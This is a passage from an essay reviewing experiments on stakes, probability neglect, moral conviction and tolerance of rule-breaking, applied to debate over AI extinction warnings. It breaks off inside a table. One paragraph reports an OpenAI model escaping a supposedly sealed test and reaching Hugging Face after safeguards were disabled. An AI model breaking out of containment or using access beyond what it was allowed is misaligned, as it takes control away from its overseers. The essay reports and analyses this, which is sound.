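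Other experiments have found larger effects, and Pinillos cites several in *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts* to defend the idea that stakes matter. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. When they describe a fixed amount of evidence and ask whether Bob knows, the stakes rarely make a difference. When they ask how much evidence Bob would need to collect to know, people consistently demand more if the stakes are higher. Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, put both kinds of question to 17 populations in 11 countries and found the same split across cultures. They conclude that people's beliefs about when to say someone knows something differ from when they actually say it.

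People seem to accept Rudner's principle when asked about it but forget it when they judge a particular claim. If they treat public warnings the same way, they may scrutinise a confident statement that AI will kill everyone, or that it certainly won't, no more closely than one about opening hours. But a story about a stranger's cheque is a weak test, because the reader loses nothing if Bob is wrong.

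### A month's income for the right answer

Economists have often said that the mistakes psychologists find in laboratories would disappear if people had enough to gain by being right. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested this by offering students in Nairobi more than a month's income for a correct answer. They chose Kenya because they could afford such large sums there. Each of the 1,236 students first answered two questions with no bonus, then two of a different kind with a bonus of about $1.30 or $130 on offer, decided at random. The researchers estimate that the larger bonus was equivalent to $2,350 in the United States.

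The questions covered four well-known kinds of mistake. One is to ignore how common something is to begin with, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Students read that 1 per cent of women screened at the age of 40 have breast cancer, that the test detects 80 per cent of cancers, and that it also gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. They then had to say how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. Most people give a figure that is much too high. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 healthy women:

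8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 7.8 per cent

A second task tested whether students looked for evidence that could prove a rule false. They saw four cards, showing a 3, an 8, green and brown, and had to choose which to turn over to check whether every card with an even number on one side was green on the other. The right choices are the 8 and the brown card, but many people turn over the green one, which cannot break the rule whatever is on its back.

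The third task was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 shillings, but the answer is 5. The fourth task tested anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The computer used each student's phone number and year of birth to produce a number close to 20 or 80. Students then said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than this number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave their own estimate.

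The first two problems also came in more familiar forms, which brought the total to six tasks. One version of the cancer question gave numbers of women and a diagram instead of percentages. One version of the card problem asked students to enforce the drinking age in a bar by deciding whether to check a beer drinker, a soda drinker, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old. The table compares results under the two bonuses on the five tasks that the researchers marked right or wrong.

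| Task | Extra time spent for $130 | Correct for $1.30 | Correct for $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Cancer or accident risk, in percentages | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Cancer or accident risk, in numbers of cases | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Drinking age | 28% | 59% | 62% |

Students spent about 40 per cent longer on each question when they could win $130, so they evidently cared about the money. Yet the Cognitive Reflection Test was the only task on which they improved by more than chance could easily explain. In the anchoring task, students who saw the higher number gave estimates about 30 points higher on average, whichever bonus they were offered. Even with a month's income at stake, students got between about 40 and 90 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task.

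The experiment was large enough to rule out anything more than a tiny benefit on the two abstract problems, but it could have missed a gain of up to 14 percentage points on the drinking-age question and up to 18 on the familiar version of the cancer and accident questions. So it doesn't show that incentives never help. Enke and colleagues also point out that people often play bargaining and strategic games more as economic theory predicts when the stakes go up.

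Before publishing, the researchers asked 68 experimental economists and Harvard students trained in the subject to predict the results. The forecasters correctly expected mistakes to persist. But on average they predicted that performance would improve by about 25 per cent with the small bonus and by another 25 per cent with the large one, and for every task they expected bigger gains than the participants made. Politicians and voters may well overestimate how much incentives improve judgement too.

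Enke and colleagues think that extra effort helps when a student only has to resist a tempting answer. For example, she can check her answer for the price of the ball by adding the two prices. Effort helps much less when someone doesn't know how to approach the problem. Each additional minute spent on a question was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of getting it right. The students were hardly more confident when more money was at stake, perhaps because they sensed that they were working harder without doing much better.

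Rewording the problem helped far more than a hundredfold increase in pay. With the small bonus, 19 per cent of answers were right when the rule was about colours and 59 per cent when it was about the drinking age, although the logic is identical.

Many warnings involve the same reasoning as the cancer question. When a rival's troops gather near a country's border, an attack may be much less likely than it looks. Almost every invasion begins this way, but so do many military exercises, and invasions are rare. Fear for the country's survival will make officials study the satellite pictures for longer, but it won't make them more likely to ask how often troops gather and then go home.

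### When pressure makes people worse

Very large rewards sometimes make people perform worse. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which 87 people in a rural Indian town each played six games testing creativity, concentration or motor skill. In one game, players had to fit nine metal pieces into a frame, and in another they had to recall the last three digits of a sequence that stopped without warning. A third of the players could earn up to 4 rupees a game, a third up to 40, and a third up to 400, which was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month.

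Players earned 35 per cent of the available money when the top prize was 4 rupees, 37 per cent when it was 40, and 20 per cent when it was 400. They reached the highest level of performance in about a quarter of the games with the smallest prize and about one in sixteen with the largest.

Ariely and colleagues discuss several ways in which high stakes could make people perform worse. People who are anxious to do well may start to think consciously about skills that work better automatically, as when a basketball player worries about how to hold the ball. Strong motivation also narrows attention, which makes it harder to solve problems that need an unusual idea. And thinking about a month's income can distract someone from the puzzle. A later experiment found that high stakes harmed performance on a task that needed thought but not on one that needed only physical effort.

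Each group had only about 29 people, and most of the games required quick or skilful play in front of an experimenter. In Nairobi, where students worked quietly at a computer with plenty of time, the large bonus caused no clear decline. The danger of choking is therefore probably greatest for people who have to act quickly, such as an officer with a few minutes to decide whether a missile warning is real, and small for a committee that spends a year drafting a law on AI.

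### Vivid losses and neglected probabilities

Frightened people tend to think about how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. After the attacks of September 2001, when many people gave up flying, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this habit "probability neglect". In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he accepts that large differences in probability usually have some effect on what people do, but he thinks strong emotion makes this effect much smaller than it should be.

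The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a $20 penalty, or of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". People then said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The table gives the median answers, as reported in Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010) and in an earlier essay by Sunstein.

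| Outcome | 1 per cent chance | 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay eighteen times as much to avoid a 99 per cent chance of the penalty as to avoid a 1 per cent chance of it. For the shock, the same increase in probability raised the amount they would pay by less than half. If avoiding a 99 per cent chance of a shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 per cent chance should be worth about ten cents, but people offered about $7.

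These shocks were imaginary. In a later study, *A shocking experiment* (Berns and colleagues, 2007), people chose between gambles that could end in real shocks, and they distorted the probabilities in much the same way as people do with money. But *Money does not stink*, which used real smells and real losses, found that people were less sensitive to probability when they gambled with a foul odour than with the sum they would have paid to avoid it. Emotion probably does make people less sensitive to probability, but the original experiment may well exaggerate the effect.

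In a test closer to a public warning, Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from their drinking water. When the question only mentioned cancer, students offered an average of $241 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 to remove a risk of 1 in a million. When it described the cancer eating away at the internal organs, they offered $250 and $211. The groups were very small, so this is only suggestive, but the vivid description seems to have raised the amount students would pay to remove the smaller risk and hardly changed the amount for the larger one.

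Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) suggest in *Risk as Feelings* that people's choices depend partly on what they feel at the time, and not only on calculation. Someone who pictures a plane crash feels much the same dread whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

Small probabilities are hard to grasp even without fear. Sunstein describes a study in which people would pay the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. People also tend to sort situations into safe and unsafe. When researchers told people the chance of dying in a car accident was 1 in 4 million per trip, 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1 in 100.

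Neglecting probability may lead people to worry too little as well as too much. A danger that seems negligible gets no attention until an accident or a frightening story makes it feel real, and then people may demand almost any measure that could protect them. People could react to the risk of human extinction in either way. Extinction is the largest loss anyone can name, but it is harder to picture than a tumour, and some listeners will dismiss it as something that doesn't happen.

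Warnings of catastrophe make this mistake easy, because speakers can describe the loss in detail but often have no agreed probability to give. Sunstein and Zeckhauser observe that politicians and campaigners often describe tragic outcomes and rarely quote probabilities. A listener imagining the death of everyone she knows may not notice that nobody has said how likely it is. Reassurance can fail for the same reason. In studies of other small risks, people became more worried after discussing them, even when most of the discussion was credible assurance that the danger was low.

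Sunstein makes an exception for cases in which nobody can assign a probability. It may then be sensible to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. Maximin gives no guidance, however, when every option has the same worst outcome. Some people will say that extinction is a case where nobody can assign a probability, but if both leaving a data centre alone and bombing it could conceivably end in human extinction, someone has to judge which is more likely to. People are also seldom completely ignorant of the probability. Somebody who cannot choose between 1 and 10 per cent may still be sure that it is not one in a trillion.

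Sunstein expects people to pay more attention to probability when they are shown what they would give up for a precaution. He cites a study in which frequent flyers were willing to spend less money and time on airport security than other passengers. A parliament that hears about a deadly virus for an hour and about detention powers for a minute would find it hard to weigh one against the other.

### From money to extinction

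A $130 bonus is a poor model of the stakes in human extinction. The Nairobi students had a few minutes and could not consult anyone, whereas people who study existential risk have years, colleagues to correct them and critics looking for mistakes. If the right way of looking at a problem matters more than effort, training and open criticism may improve reasoning where pay did not. The experiments therefore don't show that careful research on extinction is hopeless. They also give no reason to think that estimates of the risk are too high rather than too low.

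Extinction is a harder case in other respects. Every question in Nairobi had a correct answer, and the students were paid for finding it. Sunstein expects markets to reduce probability neglect, because some buyers and sellers will notice that a risk of 1 in 10,000 differs from one of 1 in a million, and prices will come to reflect the difference. An insurer that confused the two would lose money. But nobody could collect on a policy against human extinction, so no payout could bankrupt an insurer that misjudged the risk.

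Experience teaches very little as well. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. If humanity is still here when the decade ends, the first had given this a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99:

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

An observer who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now think there is about a 52 per cent chance that the second was right. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to credit the first forecaster. People can score forecasts of nearer events, such as how fast AI systems improve or how often they disobey instructions, and a forecaster who is often wrong about these deserves less trust. But someone could predict each new system's abilities perfectly and still be wrong about whether it would kill anyone.

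The personal rewards that exist are mostly for something other than accuracy. A researcher may gain attention by giving a frightening figure, or keep a job by giving a comforting one, but neither reward depends on whether she is right about 2036. She may still care deeply about the answer, since her life and her children's lives depend on it. But the students in Nairobi cared too, and even with a month's income at stake, most of them overestimated the chance that the woman had cancer.

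## Whether high stakes make people accept rule-breaking

Critics who call high-stakes claims a dangerous licence worry about how people act as well as how they reason. The evidence here is easy to misread, because approving of a broken rule is different from breaking one, and evidence of either doesn't show that a warning about the stakes caused it.

Suppose a poll finds that people who think an epidemic could kill billions are twice as likely as others to favour detention without trial. This shows what they approve of, but people approve of many things they would never do, so it doesn't show that they would lock up a neighbour themselves. It also doesn't show that a health minister's speech about billions of deaths changed their minds. They may already have trusted the police more, or found the danger believable because they already favoured detention without trial. To learn whether the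 speech made a difference, researchers have to decide at random who hears it.

### Knowing who is guilty

*When Due Process Is of No Consequence* (Skitka and Houston, 2001) tested how much people care about legal procedure when they already know the right result. In a preliminary survey, 61 students strongly agreed that justice requires courts to convict the guilty. They were neutral, on average, about letting some guilty people go free because nobody could prove their guilt.

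Another 136 students then read a mock newspaper report about a young married couple murdered during a burglary. An informer's tip had led a detective to one victim's cousin, a burglar recently out on parole. Skitka and Houston varied three other details at random. Some students read that the cousin had bragged to friends about the crime, others that a friend of his had bragged about committing it, and others only that people who knew the case disagreed about whether the cousin was guilty. The detective either was honest with the magistrate who issued a search warrant or lied to get it, and the jury either convicted or acquitted the cousin.

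Students who knew whether the man was guilty judged the fairness of the outcome mostly by whether the verdict was correct. This explained 41 per cent of the variation in their ratings, while the detective's conduct explained 3 per cent. His conduct mattered more when students did not know whether the man was guilty. On a scale from −4 to +4, these students rated the outcome 1.04 after an honest investigation and −0.41 after a dishonest one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

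In a second experiment, with 123 students, the man always died. In half the versions, a jury convicted him after a proper trial and the state executed him. In the other half, a victim's father shot him dead as police took him into the courthouse. Students who knew he was guilty thought his death about equally fair either way, and students who knew he was innocent thought it about equally unfair. Only those who were unsure rated the execution clearly fairer (0.35) than the shooting (−1.29).

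This doesn't show that the students approved of the shooting. Skitka and Houston measured how fair the outcome was with questions such as whether the man deserved what happened to him, and someone can think that a murderer deserved to die and still want to send the father to prison. When asked about the procedure, students rated the trial (0.30) fairer than the shooting (−0.23). Only about 20 students read each version, so the experiment could have missed a real difference in how they judged the guilty man's death.

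The experiments varied how sure students were of the right result but kept the stakes the same, since every version involved the same two murders. The findings therefore apply most to people who are certain what has to happen, such as someone convinced that only closing the AI laboratories can save humanity. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but doubts every proposed remedy is more like the students who did not know whether the man was guilty, and those students preferred a trial.

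### Moral conviction

Psychologists explain these results by moral conviction, a person's sense that a position rests on right and wrong rather than taste, convention or interest. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how far their view on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs. In their review, *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) conclude that people are "tolerant of nearly any means, including lying and violence" if these achieve what they think is morally right.

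That is a stronger conclusion than the trial experiments support, but the review also covers real disputes. In 2006 the United States Supreme Court upheld the right of states to decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. The strength of people's moral convictions about assisted suicide was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the Court. Opponents with strong moral convictions thought the ruling unfair and not binding, even if they had previously considered the Court legitimate. However, rejecting a ruling in a survey is very different from breaking the law, and people's convictions were not randomly assigned.

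Moral conviction is related to how much people think is at stake, but it is not the same thing. A geologist may believe that a giant volcanic eruption could kill billions of people without judging it morally right or wrong. A shopper may feel deep moral conviction about returning five dollars a cashier gave her by mistake. Skitka and colleagues warn researchers not to substitute measures of how important an issue is to people, or how certain they are about it, for measures of moral conviction, because these measures sometimes have opposite relationships with other attitudes.

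Persuading people that something does great harm may not give them a moral conviction about it. In one experiment in the review, images of aborted foetuses strengthened people's moral convictions about abortion because the images disgusted them, not because they came to see more harm. In studies of meat-eating, films about animal suffering strengthened moral convictions partly by making viewers recognise harm, although some viewers reacted against the films and came to see eating meat as less of a moral issue.

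A study of the 2012 American presidential election suggests that moral conviction can also make the stakes seem higher. People who held strong moral convictions about the candidates early in the campaign later saw more harm in electing the one they opposed. So if a survey finds that people with strong moral convictions about AI also think everything is at stake, the convictions may have come first.

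Moral conviction can also make people less willing to accept breaking a rule. Skitka and colleagues cite a study of opposition to torture in which people with stronger moral convictions were less likely to give way to a majority that disagreed with them. A warning that only torture can prevent a catastrophe might persuade someone whose strongest conviction is that the catastrophe must not happen, but it would meet more resistance from someone who is most convinced that torture is never acceptable.

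### Whether a fair procedure still counts

Many studies have found that fair treatment makes people more willing to obey the law and to accept decisions that go against them. Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, argue that a fair procedure can help people accept a result they merely dislike, but does much less to help them accept one they consider immoral.

They tested this with a report about a doctor on trial for performing an illegal late abortion. In one version the trial was fair. In the other, the prosecutor attacked the doctor in the press, opponents of abortion packed the jury, and the judge stopped the doctor from making a closing statement. Students with a strong moral conviction in favour of legal abortion accepted an acquittal and rejected a guilty verdict. The fairness of the trial made no significant difference to how they judged the verdict or whether they accepted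 it.

In another experiment, described in Skitka and colleagues' review, some people had a say in how a group divided a donation to a charity connected with abortion, and others did not. People thought it was fairer to have a say. But when they had strong moral convictions about abortion, whether they thought the choice of charity was fair depended only on the charity's position on abortion, not on whether they had a say.

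People with strong moral convictions can see that a trial or vote was fair and still reject the result. This is a problem for Cremer and Kemp's proposal that citizens' assemblies should judge drastic measures to reduce existential risk. An assembly might reassure people who are unsure what to do, but a fair vote may do little to satisfy someone who is certain that the majority's choice will lead to extinction.

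### Stolen pens and coin tosses

Mullen and Nadler also tested behaviour by marking the pens that students used with invisible ink, so that they could tell afterwards who had kept one. When the doctor was convicted, 25 per cent of the students with a strong moral conviction in favour of legal abortion kept their pens, compared with 4 per cent of the others. When he was acquitted, none of the students with that conviction kept a pen, while 15 per cent of the others did.

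These percentages come from only 40 students, the ones in the analysis who read about a conviction. Twelve of them stole three pens between them, and the other 28 stole one.

In a second experiment, 106 adults wrote about a time when someone else's immoral act had made them angry, a time when they had been frustrated in some task, or an ordinary Tuesday. They then tossed a coin in private and reported the result, knowing that tails would let them earn up to $2 more. If everyone had been honest, about half would have reported tails, but 76 per cent did so after writing about an immoral act, 63 per cent after a frustration and 61 per cent after an ordinary Tuesday.

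Only the first figure was clearly above chance, and Mullen and Nadler conclude that witnessing immorality makes people more likely to cheat. But they compared each group with 50 per cent, not with the other groups. Only 25 people wrote about an immoral act, so the difference between 76 and 61 per cent could easily be luck. The experiments suggest that people who have seen a moral wrong may become a little less careful about rules in general. Keeping a pen does not help the doctor, though, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people would break a rule to prevent a disaster.

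### Killing one to save five hundred

Philosophers' dilemmas about killing let researchers vary the number of lives at stake. Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley, but most reject pushing a stranger in front of a train to save five people. Some psychologists think this is because pushing someone is more upsetting. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) found the same pattern in versions they wrote to arouse little emotion, which suggests that people also apply rules.

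In a third experiment, people distinguished between whether an action breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong, all things considered. Someone who accepts a killing that saves many lives may therefore still think that the rule against killing applies, but that something else outweighs it, as threshold deontologists do when enough lives are at stake.

According to a leading theory, it takes mental effort to accept killing one person to save several, because people must first overcome an emotional reaction against it. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, tested whether this depends on how many people the killing would save. They had people respond to dilemmas either while doing another mental task or under time pressure. When one death would save 500 people, accepting the killing no longer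 seemed to take this effort.

If so, someone facing an emergency might accept a killing without much thought, as long as it would save enough lives. An official who has five minutes to decide and hears that millions will die may not feel the reluctance that would otherwise make her stop and think.

In *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), the philosopher Guy Kahane says he thinks most people would accept pushing a man from a footbridge to save a thousand others, or even dozens. This is his judgement, not an experimental result. He regards such a response as part of ordinary morality, which lets people override a rule in an emergency to prevent enough harm, and not as evidence that they want to maximise everyone's welfare. If he is right, most people who accept rule-breaking when the stakes are high are applying an exception they already held, not becoming utilitarians.

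People's approval of a harmful choice also depends on how researchers present the dilemma. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged a harmful choice by itself, their approval depended partly on which moral rules they accepted. When they judged it alongside the alternative, the total harm affected their approval, but the distinction between doing harm and allowing it did not. A speaker who compares one death with five hundred may therefore win more approval for killing the one person than a speaker who describes only the killing.

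Thinking about death can have the opposite effect. In *Mortality salience and morality* (Trémolière and colleagues, 2012), people reminded of death were less willing to accept sacrificing one person to save more. A warning of human extinction could have both effects, because it involves an enormous number of lives and also reminds listeners that they could die. These experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

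The dilemmas also remove most of the uncertainty in real warnings. The reader knows that the train is coming and that pushing the man will stop it. Someone considering an attack on an AI company would know neither that the company was about to cause a catastrophe nor that the attack would prevent one. In experiments that replaced death with painful but harmless electric shocks, people's answers to imaginary dilemmas only partly predicted what they did.

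### What voters will overlook

In politics, people more often must decide whether to tolerate someone else's rule-breaking. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between invented candidates whose parties and policies varied at random. Some candidates also took positions that violated democratic principles, such as fair elections, civil liberties or checks on government power.

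Nearly everyone in the United States claims to support democracy, but candidates who took an undemocratic position lost only about 11.7 per cent of their vote share. The loss fell to 3.5 per cent when the candidates had combinations of party and policy typical of real candidates. Only about 13 per cent of voters would abandon their own party's candidate for violating democratic principles if this meant voting for the other party. Voters punished candidates more severely for having an affair or underpaying their taxes than for taking an undemocratic position.

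Graham and Svolik explain this with a model in which voters care about policy and democracy. Suppose there is one policy issue. A voter loses α times the square of the distance between her preferred policy and the candidate's, and a further δ if the candidate is undemocratic. Some voters near the middle will choose the more democratic candidate whichever side he is on. The width of this group on the policy scale is:

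δ / (α × gap between the two candidates' policies)

On a policy scale from 0 to 10, with α = 1 and δ = 8, candidates at 4 and 6 are 2 points apart, and the group of voters who always put democracy first is 8/2 = 4 points wide, from 3 to 7. If the candidates stand at 1 and 9, the gap is 8 and the group is 1 point wide, from 4.5 to 5.5. If voters are spread evenly along the scale, the group shrinks from 40 to 10 per cent of voters, although everyone values democracy as much as before.

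The wider the gap between the candidates, the higher the stakes, because a voter gains or loses more depending on who wins. In the experiment, as in the model, voters punished undemocratic candidates less when the gap was wider. Because Graham and Svolik assigned the policies at random, this is causal evidence that higher stakes make people more tolerant of rule-breaking. But nobody told these voters that the country's survival was in question, and some may have voted for a candidate despite disliking his position on democracy, because they disliked his opponent's policies more.

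A real election produced similar results. On the eve of a 2017 special election for Montana's U.S. House seat, one of the candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare votes cast before the assault with those cast on election day. Voters in politically moderate precincts punished the candidate by crossing party lines, but voters in strongly partisan precincts largely stayed loyal to their party.

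### Claiming that the other side threatens democracy

Politicians who weaken democracy often say they are defending it. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in 2024, he said he was protecting the country's freedom and constitutional order. In *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, Bor and Mazepus (2026) tested whether such claims persuade people.

In the five days before the 2024 American presidential election, 3,008 adults read a news report about a state law that would let officials appoint special election commissioners and order new elections if they found wrongdoing. Bor and Mazepus randomly varied which party had passed the law and whether and how the party's spokesperson defended it. Some readers saw no defence, some read that the party had a mandate from the majority, and some read that the law was necessary to stop the other party from rigging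 elections. Every version also quoted criticism of the law from an opponent and an independent organisation.

On a scale from 0 to 1, people's support for the law was 0.10 higher when their own party had passed it. Telling them that the other party threatened elections raised support by only 0.01, which was indistinguishable from zero. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect above about 0.04.

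One reason may be that many people barely noticed the argument. Only 59 per cent could say afterwards how the spokesperson had defended the law. Among attentive readers, the claim of a threat raised support by 0.06, but this figure is less reliable because these readers may differ from others in many ways.

Bor and Mazepus then repeated the experiment with 2,000 people in Poland, using a law that would give the government more control over public television. This time they made people who had missed the main points read the report again. The claim of a threat raised support by 0.04 overall and by 0.08 among people whose favourite party had made it, but had no effect on people who disliked that party. Whether people liked the party that had passed the law still had a much larger effect, changing support by 0.20.

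These results count against the idea that a politician can make people accept almost anything by claiming that democracy is in danger. Fear of the other side could still do harm. In the last days of a bitter campaign, many Americans probably already believed that the other party threatened democracy, so one more sentence saying so may have added little. A belief built up over years could have a larger effect than a short news report. Bor and Mazepus cite research by Alia Braley and colleagues suggesting that people who value democracy may support undemocratic measures because they expect their opponents to use them first.

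Critics may also have affected the results, since every reader in these experiments heard the other side. A government that controls the news, or insists there is no time for debate, could be more persuasive.

### Anger and being ignored

Attacks such as those of September 2001 can make a population more militaristic and more conservative. Psychologists at Washington University in St. Louis attribute this change more to anger than to fear (*Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs*, WashU, 2025). If anger matters more, a warning that blames someone for a danger could have different effects from one that only describes it.

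Lawall, Michalaki and Tsakiris (2026), in *Angry losers*, tested whether anger or worry about losing an election makes people accept violence. They recruited 705 Democrats and Republicans after the 2022 American midterm elections, and 1,077 Democrats after the 2024 presidential election. Some participants read about their party's defeat along with angry or worried comments from other voters, then wrote about their own feelings. In 2022 the comparison group read about something unrelated, and in 2024 it read the election news without the emotional comments.

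The angry comments briefly made people angrier. In 2024 they raised the share of Democrats who felt very or extremely angry about the result from 44 to 54 per cent. But neither the angry nor the worried comments increased support for political violence, such as sending threats to the other party's leaders, or reduced support for democratic norms. The researchers had predicted both effects and registered their predictions in advance. They could have missed a small effect, and the worried comments did not make Democrats any more worried in 2024, when 70 per cent were already intensely worried.

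A survey from the same period did find a link between anger and support for violence in some people. In *Fueling the fire*, Turner, Reinhart and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,713 American adults between five weeks before the 2024 election and three weeks after it. They asked how angry people felt about the election season and whether they thought politicians cared what people like them believed. Among those who thought politicians didn't care, angrier people were more tolerant of violence and of undemocratic acts such as closing polling stations in areas that favour the other party. Among those who thought politicians did care, moderate anger was associated with slightly more support for such acts, but extreme anger was not.

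Dolan (2026), in *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored*, reports Turner's view that people who trust the system may turn intense anger into lawful political action. She also warns against concluding that anger causes violence, and says that tolerance for violence was very low among respondents. Each person answered only once, so the survey cannot show what came first. People who already favour violence may become angrier and lose faith in politics as a result, or a bad experience with the authorities may have caused all three.

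This survey and *Angry losers* could both be right. Long-standing anger may differ from anger that a news story stirs up for a few minutes, and anger may lead to support for violence only among people who feel ignored. Lawall and colleagues found that their material had not affected strong partisans more than others, but they did not report a comparison between people who felt ignored and people who felt heard.

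Being excluded by a political group may itself make people more hostile. AuBuchon, Stock and colleagues (2025) studied responses to such exclusion in *The Effects of Political Exclusion*. In their second study, of Joe Biden and Donald Trump supporters, excluded participants were angrier and more willing to insult or threaten opponents online, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. This was true even when their own side had excluded them. The study measured only what people said they were willing to do.

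Strong feelings about what is at stake also often accompany political activity within the rules, such as voting and campaigning, though this evidence is correlational too. PsyPost's *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results* describes a study in which people who thought the opposing candidate would destroy society expected to feel more anger and fear if he won. Those who expected to feel angrier were also more likely to vote. Skitka and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 39,000 responses in which people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to vote or campaign.

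### Cause, correlation and rare acts

The causal evidence that high stakes make people more tolerant of rule-breaking comes mainly from hypothetical dilemmas and fictional candidates. Merely telling people that the other party threatened democracy had little or no effect. The links between moral conviction and rejecting court rulings, and between anger and support for violence, are correlations. None of these experiments tested whether warning people of human extinction changes which rules they say they would break to prevent it.

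Even that experiment could miss the effect that critics fear most. Suppose a warning makes one listener in 10,000 willing to attack somebody. If 1,500 people in an experiment hear the warning, the expected number who become willing is:

1,500 × 1/10,000 = 0.15

The researchers would probably find nobody whom the warning had made willing to attack someone, and would report that it had no effect on support for violence. But if 40 million people heard the same warning, 4,000 of them would become willing to attack someone. A survey can show that a warning hardly changes the average listener, but finding out whether it changed the people who commit violence requires evidence about those people.

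## Whether warnings of extinction persuade, distract or discourage

A warning of extinction that reaches millions of people may convince them that the danger is real, distract them from other problems, or leave them feeling that nothing they do will help, even if it makes none of them violent. Researchers have tested each of these effects in experiments, but they have studied discouragement mostly using climate change.

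### The distraction claim in 2026

The distraction claim is that talk of future extinction draws attention away from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called fearmongering about existential risks "not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead.

Within a week of Jacob Coxon's posts in September 2026, critics repeated the claim that warnings of extinction distract from existing harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious, because AI executives joined in just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She didn't think it worth asking whether the executives were sincere, since the talk suited them either way.

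The science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith. He wants urgent laws to deal with fraud, child pornography, copyright breaches and political deepfakes. He cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks that claims about extinction may obscure such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. A month later, Ball argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had set the terms of the debate, and that critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

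Ball also thinks these stories shift the blame. When an OpenAI model escaped from a supposedly sealed test and got into the data platform Hugging Face, many reports said it had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. This is a fair criticism of the reporting, but people who warn of extinction also fear that companies will fail to contain their models, so the incident does not count against their warnings.

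Another charge is that warnings of doom help to sell AI, because a machine that could destroy humanity sounds powerful enough to deserve enormous investment. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, calls such warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of why investment and talk of extinction rose together. ChatGPT's success attracted money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry. Even if the warnings did increase investment, that would not show that they led anyone to neglect present harms. Lennard herself mentions that AI shares fell during the September warnings. The claim that warnings are a distraction can suit companies too. In November 2023 Nick Clegg,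 then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate challenges.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) thinks that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse, but he liked Coxon's posts because they showed what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking.

A sincere warning could distract people and a cynical one might not, so the speakers' motives don't settle whether the distraction claim is true.

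### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

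One group in each experiment read five headlines, each with a short opening text, presenting AI as a catastrophic threat. Another group read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the prose would be similar across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

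The headlines about catastrophe modestly raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
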